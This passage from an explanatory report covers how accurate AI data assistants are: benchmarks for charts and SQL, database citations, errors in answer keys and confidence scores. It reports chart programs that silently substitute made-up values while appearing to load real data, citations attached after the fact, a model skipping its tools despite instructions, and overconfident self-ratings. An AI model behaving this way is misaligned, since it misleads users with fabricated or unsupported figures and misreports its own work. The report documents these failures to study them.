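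*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set harder tasks, half of them in real spreadsheets. An agent had to produce a chart that was linked to the data cells and that a person could click on and edit. People did the same kinds of task with any help they liked, including AI assistants.

| Spreadsheet task | Best agent | People | Share of agents' errors due to inaccurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
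| Create a chart | 36% | 81% | Over 50% |
| Repair a faulty chart | 48% | 88% | 69% |
| Build a dashboard | 38% | 87% | Nearly 46% |

The scores for creating charts and building dashboards give credit for partial success, while the repair score is the share of charts fully repaired. Agents were better at repairing filters than axis scales. In another part of the test, where users made ambiguous requests and the agent could ask questions, the best agent scored 40%, compared with 80% for people. GPT-5.2 often asked the right questions but then failed to apply the answers.

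*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated the data from the drawing more clearly. Its 1,482 tasks required models to find numbers in long documents, calculate new values from them and draw a chart. On market reports, 78% of the models' programs produced a chart, and the charts passed 45% of the visual checks, with failed programs counted as zero. The models did much worse on the data behind the charts, averaging 0.15 for the source numbers and 0.28 for the calculated values on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary values. Many charts therefore looked acceptable but showed wrong numbers.

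A database assistant has an easier job because a query replaces the search through hundreds of pages, so the results on research papers are more relevant to it. On those papers, the models copied source figures fairly well, with an average of 0.69, but scored only 0.24 for the values they calculated from them. This is another reason to leave the calculation to the database. However, the models made these errors even though they wrote code for the calculations, so a query can contain the same mistakes.

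The strongest models in these two benchmarks, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old, so current ones would probably score higher. The share of errors that come from the data may change less, because getting better at drawing charts doesn't help a model choose the right column.

### Charts from code and charts from retyped numbers

The shop's `draw_chart` tool takes values that the model types into the call. Little can go wrong when the chart covers two regions, but for 200 products the model has to copy 200 values, and it has seen only 100 rows. The tool could instead take a reference to the stored query result, so that the plotting software reads every row directly.

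The second design is safer because it removes copying errors and the row limit, but only if the code reads its numbers from the data. Suleymanli and colleagues often saw Python programs that contained figures the model had typed in, especially from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A chart built from typed-in figures also doesn't update when the data changes, so Meng and colleagues required charts to refer to the spreadsheet's cells.

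*Raiven* (2026) describes chart programs that try to load the real data but switch to random or made-up values if loading fails. These programs contain the correct address for the data, so a quick look at the code would suggest the chart is genuine. A chart tool that can't load the data should show an error instead.

A model that reads the full result can still draw a bad chart. Tang and colleagues gave four models the same prepared data, so that any errors would come from the drawing. GPT-5.2's Python programs produced a chart 77% of the time and passed 52% of the visual checks. When it drew the charts as web pages instead, the figures rose to 98% and 57%. The models had only one attempt, whereas an agent can normally fix a program that crashes.

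The benefit of having a model inspect its own chart is less clear. Suleymanli and colleagues got their best results from a model that did this. But when Meng and colleagues took away the tool for viewing images, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by almost 8 points with one charting library and hardly changed with another. Models can also report misleading features that a chart doesn't have, as Claude 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 did in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026).

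Ordinary software can do part of this inspection more reliably. The instructions for a chart specify its type, its values and where its axis starts, so a short program can compare the plotted values with the query result and warn about any bar chart whose axis starts above zero. It would flag the shop's chart, whose axis starts at 250, but would miss a chart of average orders titled "Sales by region".

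## Citations for figures, and what readers can check

When the shop's assistant writes "Paid sales in the North were 300 euros", it may add a source. A page number is enough for a sentence copied from a report, because the reader can open the page and find the same words. But the database engine calculated 300 by adding 100 and 200. The total is not in any row of the shop's database and may not appear in any document, so its source is a query that ran on two named tables at a particular time.

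### A citation for the 300 euros

A link to the database's front page is accurate but nearly useless, because it would fit the wrong answers of 350 and 800 euros equally well. A citation that the manager could check needs more parts:

| Part | Entry for the 300-euro answer | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | `orders` and `customers` in the live database, matched on `customer_id` | The query read the March copy |
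| Filters | Region is North, status is paid | The refund condition is missing |
| Definition of sales | Sum of `orders.amount` in euros, without refunds, as finance counts it | The manager wanted refunds included |
| Query | The full SQL | A wrong join or formula |
| Date of the data | 5 December 2026, 10:15 | The figure is out of date |
| Rows used | Orders 101 (100 euros) and 103 (200 euros) | An order is missing or counted twice |

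The date matters because the tables change. If the shop refunds Ben's order the next morning, the same query returns 100 euros, and a manager who reruns it without knowing the date will think the assistant made a mistake. To reproduce the 300, the shop would have to keep old versions of its rows or save the result.

The application can fill in most of these entries more reliably than the model can. Because the application relayed the query, it has the exact SQL and the time of the query. It can list the two orders by running a second query with the same filters. The definition of sales has to come from a semantic layer or a person. If the model writes the citation itself, it can get the filters wrong, just as it can miscopy a figure.

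### Citing the result of a query

Database researchers studied this problem before assistants existed. They use the term "provenance" for the record of where data came from and the steps that produced it. A citation is shorter, and usually identifies the source and credits its creators. *Why Data Citation is a Computational Problem* (Buneman, Davidson and Frew, 2016) describes the task as generating an appropriate citation, given a database and a query.

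The result alone is not enough to produce a citation. A number doesn't show where it came from, and an empty result contains nothing, though a researcher may want to cite it as evidence that a search found nothing. One of their examples is a pharmacology database with hundreds of expert contributors, where the right names to credit depend on which drug family the query covers. They also expect people to omit citations or get them wrong unless software produces the citation as it extracts the data.

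Nobody can write a citation in advance for every possible query. Buneman and colleagues propose that the owners of a database write citations for certain parts of it, called views, and that a query takes the citation of the smallest view that can answer it. In symbols, a query *Q* can use the citation of a view *V* if there is another query *Q′* for which

*Q*(*D*) = *Q′*(*V*(*D*))

whatever data the database *D* contains.

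Suppose the shop's finance team defines a view called `paid_sales`, which holds every paid order with its customer's region. The query that returned 300 gives the same result when run on this view, so it can carry the finance team's citation. The query that returned 350 cannot, because it uses Ada's refunded order, which the view leaves out. The test therefore prevents a wrong total from appearing to have the finance team's approval. No program can decide for every query whether it passes the test, but practical methods exist for queries that only filter and join tables.

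Buneman and colleagues do not cover how to keep the cited data from changing or how to record the whole extraction process. A data agent needs a way to do both, because its answer may depend on ten queries.

### How citations fail

Most audits of AI citations cover web pages and documents, but the same failures can occur with figures from a database:

| Failure | Example in the shop | What would reveal it |
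|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A link to a sales report that nobody wrote | Opening the link |
| The source lacks the figure | A link to `customers`, which has no amounts | Looking for the figure |
| The source has a different year or definition | A presentation whose total includes refunds | Comparing the definitions |
| The model added the source afterwards | A figure repeated from last week's conversation, with today's tables as its source | The log of tool calls |
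| The citation is accurate but the query is faulty | The SQL that returned 350 euros | Comparing the query with the question |

Auditors usually report two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. If a reply makes four statements and cites a source for three of them, but only two of those sources support their statements, its precision is 67% and its recall is 50%. Precision can be misleadingly high if a reply cites sources for trivial remarks, such as one that repeats the title of a book the user named.

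The easiest citation error to count is a source that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. Between 3% and 13% had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and so had probably never existed. The two agents that searched widely and wrote long reports did worse on average than the models with ordinary web search (11% against 5%), mostly because of Google's agent. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

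This failure is also the easiest to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, dead links fell below 1% of the total. But a link that opens may still lead to a page without the figure. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research agents, checked whether sources supported the statements that cited them and found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for the research agents.

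Long chains of agents make this worse, because each agent passes on a summary of what it received. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces each citation error to the agent that introduced it. Changes based on this diagnosis brought modest gains of about 5 points in recall and 3 to 7 in precision.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) is closer to the database case because it examines computed figures, in papers written by AI agents that had run their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or statistic. Typical mistakes were reporting a standard deviation, which measures spread, as an average, and presenting the result of a single run as the average of several. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, the share of such misplaced numbers was 81%. The labels involved some judgement,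 since an annotator who relabelled 20 claims agreed with the original label in 75% of cases, though all the changes were towards "wrong source".

A figure can be right while its citation is wrong. If the North and the South each had sales of 300 euros, a model could cite the South's row for the North's total, and a check that compares only the numbers would accept it. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) found 27 financial records with the correct value and a citation that did not support it. A literal comparison of each record with its cited evidence caught all 27. An AI judge that withheld records scoring below 0.8 also caught them all, though one scored 0.79.

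### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished correctness from faithfulness, which also requires that the model used the source to produce the statement. If a model remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document that agrees, its citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization.

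Their experiment tested whether a model attaches citations by matching words. They took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built to cite documents, and pasted each phrase into a document that did not otherwise support it. Then they asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, and in 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before. The paper's headline figure of "up to 57%" therefore comes from one model tested on altered documents and does not measure the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use.

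Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with a control the earlier method lacked. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents whose training had rewarded correct answers. The agents post-rationalized about as often as the model they came from, though one did so slightly more.

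A manager who follows a correct but unfaithful citation will find the right number, but the model's answer may be wrong once the data changes. If the model repeats last week's figure of 300 euros and cites today's tables, it is right only until the next refund, and its reply looks identical to one that took the figure from the tables. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can establish faithfulness from a model's output alone, and looks for it in the model's internal activity instead.

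The application's log shows whether a database assistant ran a query before answering and what the query returned. The log can't prove that the model used the result, but a test can come close. Wallat and colleagues note that a faithful answer should change, or rest on other evidence, when the relevant part of its source changes. Soni's mock tools, which returned unexpected values, worked on this principle.

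An answer can be wrong even when its citation is faithful. If the query omits the refund condition, the engine returns 350 euros, the model uses that figure, and the citation can reproduce the SQL exactly. An auditor who only looks for 350 in the query result will count the citation as correct. Readers can find the error only by comparing the query with the manager's question themselves.

### Assistants for official statistics

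Official statistics, the figures published by statistical offices and international bodies, are a good test of citations because each figure has a named publisher and a documented definition, and anyone can look it up. But many of the figures are similar. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) lists 20 possible sources for growth and inflation in the G7 countries. In one of its examples, a chatbot gave a debt figure of 117.1, which matches neither the gross debt (123.256) nor the net debt (97.594) in the cited edition of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*.

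In 2024, Google's DataGemma project tried to connect language models to Data Commons, the company's collection of public statistics. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. In one, a model wrote its own figure together with a question for the database. Software then fetched the database's figure and showed it with a footnote. The fetched figure was right about 58% of the time, compared with 5% to 17% for the model's own.

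Many of the errors came from the database's question-answering system, which often returned a related statistic when it lacked the exact one. The footnote then led to a real source for a different quantity. The other method gave whole tables to a larger model before it wrote its answer. About 99% of the figures the model cited matched the tables, but roughly a quarter of the conclusions it drew from them were wrong or unsupported. The model also used figures from the tables for fewer than a third of the questions.

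These models are old, but general chatbots were still unreliable in a later IMF test, described in Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026). The researchers asked ChatGPT for the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025 and named the latest *World Economic Outlook* as the source. The answers were correct 34% of the time when they repeated the request within one conversation, and 17% of the time in separate conversations. With the publication loaded, accuracy was 14%, though they made only five attempts. A reply could therefore name the publication the user had asked for and still contain the wrong figures.

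The IMF's alternative, StatGPT, has the model write a query to an official database instead of producing the figure itself. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, say that users then receive the exact published figure "every time". That is a reasonable claim about copying, since the number comes straight from the publisher, but the number may still not answer the question. Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns that a system may return the wrong series, unit or period if a dataset is poorly described. For instance, it might treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to find.

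Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, measured how often this kind of query goes wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Each question named the dataset to use. The model tried every question three times under each of four conditions:

| What the model received | Exactly correct | Wrong among programs that ran |
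|---|---|---|
| The question only | 28% | 65% |
| A description of the dataset's codes and units | 51% | 33% |
| The description, and up to two retries with error messages | 77% | 23% |
| The description, and up to two retries without error messages | 77% | 21% |

The description cut wrong filters from 39 cases to 4. The retries helped mainly because more programs ran. The error messages made no measurable difference, but with so few questions, they could have had a moderate effect in either direction.

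Across the four conditions, 108 programs ran but gave a wrong answer. None of them had used the wrong dataset; the errors were in the filters, units, values or form of the result. A citation linking to the dataset would therefore have been accurate for all 108 answers. Some of the errors were harmless in themselves, such as a result in the wrong format, but a dataset link would not reveal a real mistake such as a figure in the wrong unit.

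Details can also disappear after a correct query. The World Bank warns on its data blog that a model may round official figures or merge separate categories, which an automatic check on written numbers only partly catches. According to the OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026), the answer may omit the reference period, a footnote about a revision and sometimes the publisher's name. It cites a study by Thelwall and colleagues in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. An assistant could likewise repeat a withdrawn statistic without mentioning the withdrawal, which is another reason to include the data's date and version in the citation.

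### Whether readers notice errors

A complete citation helps only if someone reads it and recognises what is wrong. Researchers have tested several ways to make a generated query easier to check, including showing readers the SQL, a plain-language explanation or the intermediate tables.

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested three tools with 26 people and found that all three had only limited effects on how quickly and accurately people found and fixed faulty queries. One tool broke the query into steps, explained each in plain language and showed intermediate results. Another drew the query as a diagram, and the third let the user discuss it in a chat. Ipeirotis and Zheng draw a similar conclusion from earlier research, in which interactive repair tools gave no significant gain in speed or accuracy over editing the SQL by hand.

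People who know SQL can read the query, but that expertise did not reliably protect the people in Ipeirotis and Zheng's study. People who don't know SQL depend on the explanation. *SQLucid* (2024) describes a study by Narechania and colleagues in which 12 participants appreciated explanations and wanted more help with joins and compound conditions. These findings are evidence of what users like, but they don't measure how many errors users catch.

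*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more promising result. Its tool lets the user correct a step of the explanation in plain language, then changes the query to match. The tool did better than several existing systems in a study with 24 participants and in tests on several datasets. But the team was testing its own tool, and it shared several members with the group that found little benefit from the other three. Easy repair also doesn't help a user who has no reason to suspect that the query is wrong.

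A missing condition is hard to notice in an explanation of a query. An accurate explanation of the 350-euro query would be "adds up all orders from customers in the North", and the manager would have to notice that it doesn't mention refunds. A list of the rows makes the error visible, because order 102 appears with the status "refunded". Checking every row is practical for three orders but not for 30,000. For a long list, the assistant could show totals by status instead, which in this example are 300 euros paid and 50 refunded. The manager can read either display without knowing SQL, but has to know that refunds shouldn't count. No study described here has tested such displays on managers' everyday questions.

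The evidence that citations make answers more appealing is somewhat stronger. Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed outside raters two answers to each question, one from the original model and one from the DataGemma version with footnoted statistics. The raters preferred the footnoted version 62% of the time for the smaller model and 76% for the larger one, although more than 40% of the fetched figures were wrong. The footnoted answers also contained more statistics, which the raters seemed to like, so the footnotes alone may not explain the preference. The study also doesn't show that raters trusted the answers they preferred, and the OECD says there is still no clear evidence on whether AI assistants raise or lower trust in official statistics.

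An ordinary source link probably does more to make a figure look reliable than to help a reader find an error in it. A citation with filters, a definition and a row breakdown gives readers a real chance to find errors, but the experiments so far give little reason to expect that most readers will use it to check. A company should therefore not assume that a manager has checked a figure just because the source was available. When a figure matters, someone who knows the business has to compare the filters and rows with the question before anyone uses the answer.

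## How often the answers are wrong

Accuracy figures published in 2026 for AI assistants that query databases range from under 10% to almost 95%. The figures depend not only on the model but also on which questions testers ask, how they mark the answers, whether the answer key is correct and what software surrounds the model.

### How testers mark an answer

Text-to-SQL benchmarks usually report execution accuracy, the share of test questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query, even if the two are written differently. An agent may use several queries and some Python code to reach an answer, so testers often grade its final answer instead. They may accept any number within a set margin of the correct one, or ask a person or a language model to judge.

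These rules can disagree about the same answer. The average paid order in the shop is 233.33 euros, and an assistant might report it in several ways:

| Answer | Result identical to the reference | Contains a number within 1% | Judge who knows the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233.3333 | Right | Right | Right |
| 233 euros | Wrong | Right | Probably right |
| 233.33 euros, with an extra column for the number of orders | Wrong | Right | Probably right |
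| "Either 233.33 or 275 euros" | Wrong | Right | Probably wrong |
| 235 euros, from a faulty query | Wrong | Right | Probably wrong |

Scoring that requires identical results counts harmless differences as errors. Two-thirds of the 930 failed BIRD queries mentioned earlier returned the expected data with unnecessary columns. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) tested 28 models on questions that staff had asked at ClickHouse, a database company. Of the result sets scored, 84.9% matched the expected answer only after a program paired columns with different names, such as `total_dollar_usage` and `monthly_spend`.

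A faulty query can also produce identical results. If the shop assistant's query doesn't exclude refunds, it still returns the correct 400 euros for the South, because no customer there has had a refund. Testers can expose the error by adding a refunded southern order to the test data.

Model judges are more flexible but less consistent. In ClickHouse's test, OpenAI's models graded most leniently and Google's most harshly. Brown therefore had three models vote on each answer and did not let any model grade answers from its own developer's models.

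### Errors in the answer keys

All of these rules need a correct reference answer, and two well-known benchmarks often lack one. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and two colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 263 of 498 audited examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of BIRD questions, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider with much longer queries.

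Four researchers used an AI agent to run test queries on each database and report suspected errors. Two of them independently checked every report, and all four discussed any disagreements. The agent's reports were right 83% of the time for BIRD and 89% for Spider. The researchers then searched the same databases for similar errors, and added the BIRD errors that an earlier audit had found.

In both benchmarks, about 58% of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the data or schema. Others were ambiguous, relied on mistaken subject knowledge or had a reference query that did not match the question.

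One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. Its hint equates those grades with "K-12", and the reference query ranks schools by K-12 enrolment. But K-12 includes kindergarten, so a school with many kindergarten children could wrongly come first. An assistant that correctly left those children out could then lose the mark.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 open-source text-to-SQL systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which halved its apparent error rate. The average system moved five places in the ranking, and some moved nine:

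| System | Relative change in accuracy | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | +31% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | +29% | 14 | 5 |
| GSR | +3% | 4 | 13 |
| Contextual-SQL | Fell | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | Fell | 2 | 11 |

CHESS gained partly because the annotators had counted some items more than once. On 12 questions, correcting the reference query alone changed the mark for CHESS's answer from wrong to right, and five of the original queries had left out the keyword `DISTINCT`. SFT CodeS-15B, the system that fell furthest, had made the same mistake as the annotators on two of those questions and lost both marks when the researchers corrected the reference queries.

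The new ranks are not reliable either, because with only 100 questions, each one is worth a full percentage point. The researchers also revised each example until they and their AI agent agreed, which could favour systems that interpret questions as that agent does. Still, the rankings on the original and corrected questions had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. An unusual sample probably doesn't explain this, since the ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set.

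### Whether text-to-SQL is solved

High benchmark scores can overstate the accuracy of text-to-SQL systems. The best systems reach 91.2% on the original Spider, according to Ma and colleagues, but Spider's questions and answers have been public since 2018. Brown gave models the first 60% of a Spider question and asked for the rest. The model that remembered most completed the questions almost word for word, with a similarity of 0.89 out of 1. On ClickHouse's private questions, the average similarity was 0.06. A model that has memorised a question may also have memorised its answer. A system can also gain marks by repeating the annotators' mistakes, as SFT CodeS-15B's results illustrate.

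Low scores don't establish that the task is unsolved, because some answers marked wrong are correct. In Jin and Zhu's test, correcting the questions changed about 24 of each system's 100 marks on average, 16 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. A lead of a few points on the uncorrected BIRD questions is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another. The error rate for Spider 2.0 may have changed since the audit, because its maintainers updated the reference queries in October 2025.

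### The Data Agent Benchmark

Text-to-SQL tests also leave out much of what a data agent does, because each question needs only one query on one database. Ma and colleagues built their Data Agent Benchmark to cover the rest. The current version has 104 questions on 17 datasets across four database systems (PostgreSQL, MongoDB, SQLite and DuckDB).

The researchers interviewed six companies about their data and then altered public datasets to make them similarly messy. For example, they moved books' publication dates into sentences and wrote contract amounts in forms such as "1.5M" and "one million five hundred thousand dollars". An agent has to match inconsistent identifiers to answer 73% of the questions, extract values from text for 84%, and apply specialist knowledge for 62%.

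They tested three agents without internet access and gave each one five attempts at every question. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, both of which can run database commands and programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in the simpler four-tool agent from the first section.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | $484 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | $294 |
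| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | $705 |

Pass@1 is the estimated probability that a single attempt gives the correct answer. If two of five attempts at a question are right, its pass@1 is 40%. Under pass@5, a question counts as solved if any of the five attempts is right, and the best agent scored 70%. Pass@1 is more relevant to a manager who asks once and would have no way to tell which of five answers was right.

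The agents' ranking depends on how the researchers average the results. They give each dataset equal weight, so a dataset with two questions counts as much as one with 13. If every question counted equally, GPT-5.5 would score about 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would rank above Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 50% to 48%.

The benchmark's marking is also generous. A program checks whether the correct value appears in the response and ignores any wrong values beside it. "Either 300 or 350 euros" would pass, although the manager would still have to guess. The share of answers a user could safely rely on may therefore be below 57%.

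GPT-5 classified 196 failed attempts, one for each question an agent had got wrong. Of those that ended in a wrong answer, it attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a faulty plan and 11% to the wrong data. Ma and colleagues report that planning and implementation together accounted for 90%, though the two rounded figures add up to 88%. hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, which covers a talk by one of the researchers, adds that agents often wrote a plan and followed it even after the data contradicted it.

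The split between planning and implementation errors is uncertain. A second model, GPT-5.4, attributed 44% of failures to implementation and 42% to planning. A researcher's labels fully matched GPT-5's in 20 of the 30 attempts reviewed. Brown used similar categories and found that, for every model with a substantial number of failures, faulty plans made up 53% to 82% of them. Runtime errors were almost absent.

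The first version of the benchmark, from March 2026, had 54 questions on 12 datasets, and the best agent scored 38%. Both the questions and the models have since changed, so the rise to 57% does not reliably measure progress.

Results on the older questions have improved much more. EPIC Data Lab, the Berkeley group behind the benchmark, runs a public leaderboard where developers' agents attempt each of the 54 questions at least five times. Torres and Mills (2026), in *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, report that their company's agent scored 94.67%, ranking first among 40 entries at submission. The agent uses a learned map of how columns and records in different databases correspond. Without the map, it scored 84.13% with Claude Opus 5, compared with 55.51% for the benchmark's own agent with Claude Opus 4.6. The map added about 10 points, so most of the gain came from a newer model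 and different agent software.

These 54 questions are therefore close to solved, but the result is weaker evidence of how well the agent would handle a new company's data. The questions had been public for months, so developers had time to learn what kinds of problem to expect, although the rules barred them from giving their agents the answers or benchmark-specific clues. The company that built the agent has not released its code, so others can't easily try it on different data.

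### DataSpace and the software around the model

*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) marks answers much more strictly. Each of its 410 tasks comes with a folder of data files, PDFs and sometimes videos, in Chinese, English or both. The agent has to return a complete table. The names and order of its columns don't matter, but one extra or missing column makes the whole answer wrong.

With the same agent software, Grok 4.5 got 66.3% of the tasks right, GPT-5.6 Sol got 64.6%, and the weakest of the six models got 28.5%. All six models solved 56 of the tasks, and all six failed 76 others. Every model scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on tasks that needed a join.

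The marking rule accounts for many of the failures. Of the 136 Grok 4.5 failures the researchers examined, 77 (57%) involved the wrong columns or rows in the final table. In 60 of these cases, the agent already had the result it needed and then added or left out columns. If all 60 had counted as correct, its accuracy would have been 81%. That is an upper limit on the share of answers users would have accepted, because some of the tables lacked a column they had asked for. Only three failures came from choosing the wrong source.

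Li and colleagues also ran the same model, MiMo-V2.5, in five agent programs, which control the instructions, the tools and how much of the conversation the model receives. It scored between 31.0% and 46.3%, depending on the program. A company that chooses a model from a leaderboard and runs it in different software could therefore get a very different result.

The same software can also help one model and harm another. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks. In a simple agent, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 46% and 82%, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.5, the best model in Ma and colleagues' test, scored between 3% and 63%. It answered 54% of the tasks without using any tool, despite instructions to compute values from the data.

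The researchers then added a planner, specialist agents and a verifier. This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 35 points, because the planner required evidence that the model had not looked for on its own. But the additions lowered the accuracy of the three strongest models by an average of 5 points and raised their cost by about 70%. The verifier approved 87% of these models' wrong answers.

Once the agents had looked at the data, their most common mistakes were selecting the wrong part of it and misreading documents. This may be consistent with Ma and colleagues' findings, because they would probably classify a wrong filter on the right table as a faulty plan or implementation.

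Scores also depend on a model's settings. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of large company workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 gained about 27 points when the testers raised its reasoning effort from low to extra-high. It led the next three models, whose scores were too close for the benchmark to rank, by 8 to 10 points.

The data-mining competition KDD Cup 2026 used DataSpace as its official test. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), written by people who helped organise the competition, compared the code of the ten best entries. Nine limited how often the agent could try to repair its work. Seven turned documents or videos into structured data and then checked the content or coverage, for example by counting rows. These habits are sensible, but the comparison can't show that they caused the high scores, because it didn't include weaker entries or test each habit separately.

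The winning entry also shows that an agent can miss data it needs even when its repeated attempts agree. The entry chose relevant tables by voting, and in five of the 33 tasks that the organisers could check, it left out a table that the reference solution used. In two of those cases, the table received no votes in any of five rounds.

### Vendors' tests of newer models

Some companies that sell data tools have tested newer models on questions closer to everyday business use. Hex's *Introducing DataBench* presents 100 tasks about an invented office-supplies company. The agents completed them inside Hex's own product. Claude Opus 5 did best at high reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5 scored 85 out of 100 and was the only model that never did worse with more effort. No combination of model and effort scored below 50%.

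The tested models did better on factual questions (75%) than on open-ended decisions (66%). They did worst on ten trap tasks (54%), in which the obvious answer was wrong. In one, the models had to say which customers to call about unpaid bills. Two billing systems had conflicting data, and a separate record showed that most of the listed customers had already paid. Only Claude Opus 5 passed this task. Opus 5 scored worse at the two effort settings above "high" because it sometimes replaced a correct simple answer with a complicated wrong one.

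Hex designed the tasks, keeps them private and has an interest in making data analysis look hard enough to need its product. A language model marked the answers using detailed instructions. Three rounds of marking gave the same result 96% of the time, but the model could have repeated the same mistakes. The test is most useful for comparing kinds of task, and less useful for its exact scores.

ClickHouse's test has the advantage of using real questions. The best model in the test, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 76.6% of 201 questions correctly, and its full run cost $52. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 65.7% for $1.

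However, no person had established the right answers. Three models answered each question, and Brown counted a result as correct if at least two of them agreed on it. All three agreed on only about half of the questions, and nobody knows how often they agreed on a wrong answer. Brown also dropped 39 questions on which all three disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest.

### From a test score to wrong answers a day

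A particular company's assistant may give wrong answers less often than these benchmark scores suggest. Benchmark designers often choose difficult questions, while a company's staff may mostly ask for simple totals. A benchmark can also count a missing answer as a failure, as DataSpace does, even though a missing answer doesn't mislead anyone.

Other differences could make a company's error rate higher than the benchmark's. Ma and colleagues reworded ambiguous questions and left out open-ended ones such as "why are my sales going down?", but managers ask both kinds. A company may also have undocumented rules or use a cheaper model. Nobody can tell from the benchmark score alone whether these factors outweigh the effect of easier questions.

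An assistant with a high accuracy rate can still give many wrong answers. If it answers 1,000 questions a day and is right 95% of the time, it gives 50 wrong answers a day, most of which probably look like the correct ones. Over 250 working days, that adds up to 12,500 wrong answers.

The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose 900 of the questions are simple and the assistant gets 99% of them right, while 100 are hard and it gets 60% right:

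| Questions | Number a day | Accuracy | Wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 900 | 99% | 9 |
| Hard | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 95.1% | 49 |

The hard questions are a tenth of the total but account for about 80% of the errors. This assistant would score 60% on a benchmark made up of such questions, while the company could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy overall. If managers mostly ask hard questions, 60% is the better estimate of the accuracy they will see.

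The risk of an error also grows with the number of figures in a report. If each of ten figures has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. But the errors may not be independent. If the assistant misunderstands what the company means by "sales", every sales figure could be wrong.

A company can estimate its assistant's accuracy by having someone who knows the data check a random sample of real answers. If 190 out of 200 are right, the estimate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. At 1,000 questions a day, that means roughly 30 to 90 wrong answers. To halve that range, the company would have to check about four times as many answers. It would also have to repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the software around it.

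## Confidence scores and withholding doubtful answers

Even if an assistant is right 95% of the time, the company using it doesn't know which 5% of the answers are wrong. The wording doesn't help, because a language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Asking the model how sure it is helps only a little. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini review its own queries for 800 BIRD questions, revise them where needed and state its confidence. Its average stated confidence was 97%, but only 47% of the queries were right.

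Some assistants therefore calculate a separate confidence score for each answer. The application uses the score to decide whether to show the answer, show it with a warning or withhold it.

### Ranking and calibration

A useful confidence score gives right answers higher values than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.4. The right answer scores higher in four of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random scores would have an average AUROC of 0.5, and scores that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1.

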